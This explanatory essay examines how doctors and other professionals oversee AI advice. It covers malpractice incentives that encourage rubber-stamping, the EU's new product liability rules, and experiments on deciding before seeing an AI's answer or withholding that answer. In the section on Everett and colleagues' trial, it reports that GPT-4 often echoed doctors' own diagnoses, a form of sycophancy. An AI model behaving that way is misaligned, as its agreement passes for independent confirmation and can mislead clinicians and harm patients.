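Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's working method mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Of the participants told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told that the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then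 again with it. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the second look or the independent first opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

The patient in the story suffers the same brain damage either way, so the experiment doesn't measure whether double reading makes care safer. A hospital could adopt the practice and reduce its legal risk without catching any more bleeds.

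Mock jurors also can't show what a real jury would do. They read a short story alone, while real jurors hear rival medical experts and argue with each other before voting, so 53% of individuals siding with a patient doesn't mean patients would win 53% of trials. Most malpractice cases settle, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out, although what lawyers expect a jury to do affects the size of the settlement. Every story begins with an injured patient, so these experiments don't measure how often an override leads to harm or how often a harmed patient sues.

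### When is it safer to approve than to disagree?

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI's advice is wrong. Let *F* be the penalty for following wrong advice and *O* the penalty for overriding right advice. Both are averages that allow for the chance that nobody sues. Following the advice costs the doctor *pF* on average, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*O*. Overriding is therefore cheaper only when

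*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If the two penalties are equal, the doctor is better off overriding whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If *O* is three times *F*, she has to be more than 75% sure it is wrong.

A high threshold can make checking pointless. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a careful look at the file raises a concern in 80 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. The AI is then wrong in 64% of the cases that worry the doctor (80 of 125). If the penalties are equal, she should override all 125 answers, correcting 80 errors and overriding 45 correct ones. If *O* is three times *F*, her expected penalty is 0.64*F* for following an answer that worries her and 1.08*F* for overriding it, so she should approve all 125 and let every error through.

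In that situation, a doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would have no reason to open the file, because nothing she was likely to find there would change her decision. The legal penalties would lead her to rubber-stamp the advice even if she had the time and skill to spot its mistakes. Real doctors also care about their patients, but Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice rules may still influence them indirectly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

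The brain-bleed experiment gives a rough idea of the penalties. When the radiologist had overridden a correct AI, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient (*O*), and 50% did when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong one (*F*). If the damages and the chance of a lawsuit were the same in both cases, the threshold would be 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.5), or about 59%. If reading the scan twice cut *O* to 52.9% and left *F* unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 51%, although *F* might fall too.

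This estimate leaves out the difference between an AI's alarms and its all-clears. If a radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan and probably doesn't sue. If the radiologist dismisses a true alarm, the patient may die. Suppose the second mistake costs the radiologist 20 times as much as the first. Overriding an alarm is then cheaper only if the radiologist is more than 95% sure that it is false (20/21). With an all-clear, the worse mistake is to follow the AI, so a 5% suspicion that it is wrong is enough to justify another scan (1/21). Liability would then encourage radiologists to accept the AI's alarms without scrutiny but to question its all-clears.

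Some of that caution is good for patients, because a missed bleed is worse than an unnecessary scan. The law distorts care when the gap between the penalties for these two errors is larger than the gap between their harms. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. His colleague Grayson Baird adds that extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone pays for them.

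### Doctors, hospitals and vendors disagree

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, takes the traditional view. Its April 2024 policy, quoted in Ashoo (2026), *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any resulting harm. There is a good case for this, since the doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and refuse the advice. A patient also should not have to trace a software supply chain to find someone answerable, and the boards have no power to discipline a software company.

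This view may hold a doctor responsible for advice she can't check. Ashoo, a physician, points out that an AI can summarise every study correctly and still combine them into the wrong recommendation, an error that checking its citations won't reveal. Ashoo also reports a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false information in GPT-4o's answers, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. The study used simulated cases, so experienced doctors in real clinics may do better. But if clinicians can't recognise an error, making them liable for it gives patients someone to sue without making care much safer.

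The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants others to bear more of the loss. Its October 2026 issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the AMA's argument that doctors can't be the last barrier between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. The AMA also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

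In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor to be responsible for the resulting errors. Bettelheim's article on the proposal gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify.

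The AMA is right that a doctor shouldn't be liable for a fault she could not have found, especially in a tool her employer made her use. But a broad shield could make rubber-stamping worse. If a doctor isn't liable for following wrong advice, *F* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. She would then never have a legal reason to override the AI, because she could still be sued for overriding it wrongly. The shield would be safer if it applied only to doctors who had examined the case, and if it also protected reasonable overrides.

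The doctor's protection would also depend on what counts as using the product "as intended", which the vendor could determine through its instructions. If those instructions said that a doctor must independently verify every recommendation, any doctor who missed an error might have used the product incorrectly and lost the protection.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their AI systems' performance, because outsiders find it hard to spot flaws in them. That is reasonable for flaws inside the software, but hospitals decide which tools to buy, how many cases each doctor has to review and whether anyone checks the results. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

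HeartWise made the vendors' case on liability more directly in *Sampson*, comparing its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. The comparison is fair for a tool that reports measurements, but less convincing for one that drafts the diagnosis and treatment plan, because the doctor then receives a conclusion generated by the vendor's product. Nature's *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (July 2026) proposed determining who is responsible by how large a role AI has in the patient's care, which would distinguish between these two kinds of tool.

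### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. With AI advice, who could have avoided the harm most cheaply depends on the type of error.

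Suppose the tool that drafts replies about ibuprofen isn't connected to patients' kidney results. If 5,000 doctors each handle 200 such messages a year and spend a minute per message checking the results themselves, they use nearly 17,000 hours annually. The vendor might be able to connect the tool to the results with 2,000 hours of programming, so it should bear the loss. But if the patient mentions a recent kidney problem in her message and the draft doesn't account for it, her doctor can catch the error just by reading the message. And if the hospital has delayed installing an update that fixes the fault, the hospital could have prevented the harm with the least effort.

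This approach avoids treating every approved error as the doctor's fault. It also gives vendors a reason to fix flaws that thousands of doctors would otherwise each have to catch. But courts would have to work out who could have prevented each error and at what cost, often from evidence that only the vendor holds. A small vendor might also be unable to pay, which is a good argument for the AMA's insurance requirement.

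Once a court has decided who owes the patient, the hospital and the vendor can shift the loss between themselves through a contract that the patient has no part in negotiating. In theory, a hospital that knows it can't inspect the software will pay more for a licence in which the vendor accepts the risk, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### The EU's new product liability rules

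The European Union has moved more of the risk to vendors. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company can be liable for faults its updates introduce, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

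Under these rules, a vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured patient. That liability also isn't reduced when someone else, such as the doctor, contributed to the harm, although the vendor may be able to recover part of the money from them. A clause like HeartWise's, which left final decisions to the clinic, would therefore not excuse the European vendor of a defective tool. The clause could still affect whether the tool counts as defective, because courts consider a product's instructions and foreseeable uses.

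The change has limits. It covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so many existing tools will stay under the old rules. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a wrong answer alone does not prove that, since even a good diagnostic tool makes mistakes. Countries may let companies avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it will not help a client who loses money because a law firm relied on a faulty AI draft. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

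The directive could also discourage doctors from overriding AI advice. A patient harmed because a doctor followed wrong advice may now be able to claim from the vendor as well, but if the doctor overrode right advice, there is no defect and the doctor or hospital is still the obvious one to sue. If vendors came to bear half the doctors' losses from following wrong advice, *F* would halve while *O* stayed the same, and a doctor who had faced equal penalties would need to be 67% sure of an error before overriding, up from 50%. Better tools might make up for this, since vendors would have more reason to prevent errors. Legislators could also reduce *O* by protecting doctors who recorded, at the time, the evidence that led them to reject the AI's advice, a condition that would require doctors to look at the evidence first.

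## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer help?

Looking at the evidence before seeing the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion we see and adjust too little from it. A doctor who opens the ibuprofen draft first starts from the view that occasional tablets are fine and looks for a reason to change it. If she has to record her own advice before the draft appears, she needs to look at the patient's file to decide what to advise. If her advice differs from the draft, she then knows where to look again.

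Experiments partly support this reasoning. People who decide first usually copy fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they may also ignore more of its good advice. In two medical trials published in 2026, participants who decided first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first.

Many systems already in use show people the AI's answer before they make their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to judge the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Officials see the software's rating, then validate or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues simulated this arrangement with volunteers who read witness statements and judged whether defendants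 were guilty. Wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy most when volunteers saw them before giving their own judgment.

A person's own first answer can be an anchor too. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice as (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. The paper treats this as moderate anchoring on the AI. But moving halfway is also a sensible response to an equally good colleague's second opinion, so the average doesn't show whether the experts moved on the right cases.

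### Three ways to make people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extended it to AI-assisted writing.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first of three forcing designs, participants answered, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to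 wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who answered the same questions without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes.

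Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general and rejected more of its good advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. Making people wait may have worked just as well.

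Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI's advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for companies selling such tools, because the version customers like best may let the most errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard. Their figures support this for the complete task, but both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers). In another experiment,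 cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Radiologists who seldom changed their minds

Specialists doing their normal work might respond differently from online volunteers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their own.

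The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Its confidence was nearly the same for findings just above and just below that line, so a jump there in how often radiologists reported findings suggests that the flag swayed them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately and 11 points for those who decided first. Most of this gap came from findings that were not urgent. The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care.

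Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's results rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This may have been a mistake, since the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists were right on 90%, even with its help. Those who saw the AI's results immediately were right on 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

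Deciding first also seems to have made radiologists less likely to ask for a second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start. For urgent findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates are rough, because some of the 19 radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But if the pattern is real, deciding first could make radiologists less likely to consult a colleague, which is one of the better protections against mistakes.

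### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a test of whether deciding first helps people notice that an AI has stopped working (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and most of the rest were doctors still in training. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half answered before seeing the AI's classification and could then change their answer, while the other half saw the AI's classification first.

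The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding first did not improve performance overall, and in the last block those who decided first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others.

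With 24 people in each group and ten sounds per block, the spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the gap in that last comparison. The experiment therefore shows no sign that deciding first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

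Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Those who decided first were clearly less confident in their initial answers by the third block, although these answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative, and there are reasons for caution. A fall in trust was harder to detect because participants rated trust only twice per block but confidence on every sound. Average trust in the AI and average confidence after seeing its answer also fell by almost the same amount over the whole experiment, just over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

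Some of the self-doubt was reasonable, given what the participants had been told. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right and she is wrong on 19.2% of sounds (0.96 × 0.2), while she is right and the AI is wrong on 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 86% of the time, so she should usually accept its answer.

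If the AI is wrong about every sound, however, she and the AI disagree whenever she is right, so she would see about eight disagreements in ten sounds instead of the expected two or so. Participants who decided first could see this clue because they had just recorded their own answers, but they were no more likely than the others to report noticing the decline.

In the final block, the researchers also replaced the visual trace that normally accompanied each heart sound with the trace of a different recording, as an extra hint that the system was malfunctioning. We therefore can't tell how much of the result came from this mismatch and how much from the AI's wrong answers. The mismatch probably didn't confuse participants much by itself, since their first answers to these recordings were about as accurate as in earlier blocks. The blocks also always came in the same order, and few real tools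 go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

### An AI that repeated the doctor's answers

Deciding first can also change what the AI says. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each case before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctors answered first using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and revised their answers after reading the AI's response. In both groups, the AI could compare its reasoning with the doctor's and criticise each diagnosis.

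Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone, but there was no separate control group, and the 75% is the average for the first answers of the doctors who decided first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better than those who decided first (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

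Doctors who decided first did use the AI's advice. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they read it and fell in 12. But the advice may have been worse than what the other group received. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it often seems not to have done so.

To check, the researchers compared the AI's lists of diagnoses with those that doctors had written before using it. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases when the AI had received that doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had analysed the same patients without seeing any doctor's answers. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small (29 cases from each group, covering two patients), but the gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

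Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train them on answers that people rated highly. If a doctor has made the wrong diagnosis, an AI that repeats it may be worse than no second opinion, because the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

The trial therefore compared doctors who saw an independent AI analysis with doctors who often saw one that partly repeated their own. It gives good reason not to paste one's answer into a chatbot before asking for its opinion, but it isn't a clean test of whether deciding first helps. Developers can fix this without a better model by having the AI analyse the case before the doctor types anything and hiding the result until she has recorded her answer.

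### How often does the AI have to be wrong?

Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from how often the AI was wrong. Suppose deciding first raises accuracy by *G* percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *L* points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when

*e* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In a recent experiment with trainee teachers, deciding before seeing the AI's advice helped when the advice was bad and made little difference when it was good. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave students at a Chinese university classroom problems and asked them to choose a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the advice was bad, students who decided first got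 53.5% of answers fully correct, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, students who decided first got 65.2% fully correct, compared with 66.2% for the others.

| Experiment | Gain when the AI is wrong (*G*) | Loss when the AI is right (*L*) | Error rate above which deciding first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, classroom problems | 16 points | 1 point | about 6% |
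| Buçinca and colleagues, meals (all three forcing designs) | 19 points | about 5 points | about 21% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-ray findings on which experts mostly agree | 4 points | 2 points | about 33% |

These thresholds are rough, especially because the losses are small and uncertain. In Yan's experiment, the true loss could be zero or several times the estimate. But all three thresholds are well above the error rate of a very good tool. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, each row implies that deciding first would slightly or moderately reduce average accuracy. A hospital might still want staff to decide first if the errors this catches are more dangerous than the ones it causes, or if the tool's error rate could rise without anyone noticing.

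The trade-off may also be avoidable. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud, and were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis. Those who decided first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning than physicians who received the advice at the start. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them and were better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas the veterinary radiologists mostly became harder to persuade.

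### After the two answers disagree

Recording an answer makes disagreement visible, but people still have to decide whom to believe. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience and were doing a familiar job, nearly always kept their own answers. The heart-sound participants, who rated their own listening skills as average and had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, deferred to it too often. Neither tool gave reasons for its conclusions, so someone who disagreed could do little except look or listen again. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* could examine the AI's reasoning, which may be why they handled disagreements better. No experiment here varied only whether the AI gave reasons, so this remains a hypothesis.

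Deciding first also can't expose a mistake that the person and the AI share. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that showed the AI's answer only when it contradicted the user's. Eighty-six people judged whether two photographs were of the same person, helped by an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When the AI contradicted them, they switched 44% of the time. They resisted most of the wrong advice they saw, but in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement. Overall, they were right 93.2% of the time, not significantly more often than when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

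A clinician and an AI are likely to make the same mistake when the case itself is misleading, such as a heart attack that looks like indigestion. A clinic that reviewed only their disagreements would miss these mistakes.

### The first answer as evidence

If an approval log includes first answers, an auditor can also compare a sample of them with the correct answers to see how well a doctor reads cases alone and how often she abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Over several years, first answers could also show whether her unaided skill is declining. RisCanvi's two buttons, which let an official only validate or modify the software's rating, produce no such record.

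Recording first answers could also help a hospital catch a failing tool. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed a problem, but a simple program that counted disagreements between the AI and their first answers would probably have detected a sharp rise. One doctor might blame such a rise on a bad day, but if it happened to 20 doctors in the same week, the hospital would have good reason to suspect the software.

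A first answer is good evidence only if the person had to work it out. Fogliato and colleagues set every answer on their form to "no" and every probability to 0% by default. About three quarters of the probability estimates stayed at 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists had ruled those findings out or just left the defaults in place. A blank field that the user has to fill in would be better, although a hurried doctor could still enter a guess and wait for the AI.

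Deciding first may add little time. The veterinary radiologists took about as long per image either way, and in Everett and colleagues' trial deciding first added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes, a difference that could have been chance. Getting professionals to accept the extra step may be harder. The radiologists who decided first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its results immediately. Patients may be more enthusiastic, since participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* said without prompting that they preferred doctors to form a view before consulting the AI.

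Deciding first suits a diagnosis better than a drafted document. If the doctor had to write her own reply about ibuprofen before seeing the AI's, the draft would save her no time. But she could look at the kidney result and choose between "safe to continue", "stop" and "check something first" before opening the draft. Choosing would take a few seconds, and she would easily notice if the draft contradicted her choice.

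## What happens when the tool withholds its answer?

Withholding removes the AI's answer altogether, whereas having the professional decide first only delays it. The professional can't copy the AI's mistakes but also loses its help when it is right. The few direct tests of withholding are encouraging, but they mostly used lay people and simple tasks, and in some the AI was never wrong.

### Five ways to help without answering

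Suppose the patient asking about ibuprofen has just started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and a blood test in March showed that her kidneys work less well than a year ago. A tool could help her doctor in five ways without drafting a reply.

| Form of withholding | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence without a conclusion | The March kidney result beside last year's, with a list of the patient's current drugs |
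| Arguments for and against each option | For continuing: she takes ibuprofen rarely, and knee pain stops her exercising. Against: it could harm kidneys that are already weaker. Similar lists for paracetamol and for an anti-inflammatory gel |
| Questions or hints | A prompt asking whether her kidney function has changed since last year |
| Criticism of the doctor's own answer | Nothing until the doctor writes that occasional ibuprofen is fine, then a note that this overlooks the March result |
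| Silence on selected cases | An empty reply box, although the tool drafts replies to most other messages |

These forms leave the doctor with different amounts of work. If she sees the kidney results, she still has to know why they matter for ibuprofen. If she sees only the question, she has to look up the results too. If the tool only criticizes her decision, she has to make one first, and if it stays silent, she gets no help with this patient.

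### Explanations without recommendations

The best-known test of giving people evidence without a conclusion is *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022). Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

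The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who went from 60% to 80% correct scored 0.5. They tested three kinds of AI help in separate experiments. In each one, participants also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether they were right.

| AI help on the second question | Improvement with the help | Improvement on the third question | Improvement on the third question after no AI help |
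|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation clearly helped them learn. Gajos and Mamykina infer that people thought harder about the explanation when they had to work out the answer from it. A replication with new participants gave similar results. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26).

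However, people needed very little reasoning to get from the explanation to the answer. A typical explanation was that avocados are a significant source of fat, which nearly settles the question if only one meal contains avocado. The AI was also always right, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice a misleading explanation. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only version but to the answer in the other two, so some of the extra learning may have come from the arrows.

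### Arguments on both sides

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI". With such a tool, a doctor chooses which diagnoses to consider, and the tool shows her the evidence for and against each one. An ordinary diagnostic tool recommends a diagnosis and gives reasons for it, so the doctor spends her effort reacting to that recommendation.

Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this design in 2024. Participants who saw evidence for and against the possibilities they chose made more accurate decisions than either those who got a recommendation or those who got an explanation without one. They relied on the AI less, but they were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to go against it when it was right.

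Evaluative AI depends on the user thinking of the right possibility. A doctor who never considers a blood clot won't ask for the evidence about one. The tool could suggest possibilities, but a short list is already part of an answer.

Showing both sides may not help much if the recommendation stays on the screen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. One version explained the case for both labels. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with the AI's prediction and its confidence, and made people more likely to accept the prediction whether it was right or wrong. According to the reanalysis, explanations could do much more good if they helped people use the information in the case itself, which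 is a reason to show the doctor the kidney result, whatever else the tool shows her.

### Questions, hints and criticism

There is less evidence on questions and criticism. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an experiment on each. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically sound. People spotted more flawed statements when the AI turned its reasoning into a question than when it explained it, even though the explanations were always correct. But they could find the logical flaws by reading the statements, whereas a doctor may need to know about a drug interaction before she can make sense of a question about kidneys.

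The other experiment, by Chiang and colleagues, gave groups an AI recommendation and a chatbot that played devil's advocate. Groups seemed to rely on the recommendation more appropriately when the chatbot argued against it. This only indirectly supports having a tool offer criticism while withholding its answer, because the groups could see the AI's answer. A tool that criticises a doctor's own answer must also be able to disagree with her, and the chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated the doctors' diagnoses.

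A hint can also be a partial explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. All of them saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, and least likely when they saw a full one. The experiments therefore support full explanations more than partial ones, but they didn't test withholding the answer itself.

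### Silence on some cases

Withholding advice on some decisions can change how people treat the advice they get on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, and on two of the middle decisions these participants saw only "No advice available". Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

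| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after some silence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between how confident and less confident people reacted was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident could have been due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted when the tool withheld its answer, so a hospital couldn't assume that its best doctors would respond like the confident participants.

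Withholding the AI's advice at times seems to have kept confident people receptive to it. When their first decision was wrong, confident people in both groups accepted advice about equally often before any was withheld (57% and 61%). Later, the rate fell to 41% among those who always got advice, while it was 67% among those who had sometimes gone without it. Wolczynski and colleagues think withholding advice spared confident users the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own, but they estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about two percentage points.

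Accepting more advice did not necessarily mean using better judgment, because the AI's recommendations were always sound. If the tool had sometimes erred, withholding its answers in the same way might have led confident people to accept more of its mistakes. The researchers also chose at random which answers to withhold. A real tool would probably withhold answers when its confidence was low, and users could learn to treat a missing answer as a warning.

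Withholding an answer could be dangerous if users took it to mean that nothing was wrong, as the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment seem to have done. An empty reply box makes it obvious that the doctor has to write something, but an unmarked scan looks the same whether the software found nothing or withheld its answer. The display should show which of these happened.

A tool might also withhold its answer when it has nothing to add. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an announcement of MIT research, reports that AI help can make people less accurate if they don't realise it repeats what they already know. For example, a doctor worried about the March kidney result might treat an AI warning based on that same result as independent confirmation.

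### Security analysts and uncertain drafts

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied what professionals did in live work when an AI gave them evidence but no firm verdict. They built an AI assistant for a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks on the university's network. The assistant searched the centre's records, then drafted a report with a recommended action and a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026, and the analyst who closed each alert remained responsible for the decision.

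The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 alerts (91%) but agreed with its verdict on only 72 (67%). The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain. On these, the analysts kept most of the write-up but made the decision themselves, closing 26 as benign and leaving 12 as uncertain. They removed the recommended action on 24 of the 40.

The analysts often had information that the assistant lacked. Fifteen of the 26 alerts they closed as benign concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such services can be a sign of an attack, but the analysts knew that students at the university often run them on their own devices. The assistant had no record it could search to find this out.

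However, the analysts lowered the assistant's verdict on 34 alerts and raised it on only two, and they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. The benign verdicts may all have been right, since most security alerts are harmless. But closing an alert as benign is the quickest way to finish it, and Banstola and colleagues did not have independent experts check the decisions. A fair test would include real attacks that the assistant had wrongly called benign.

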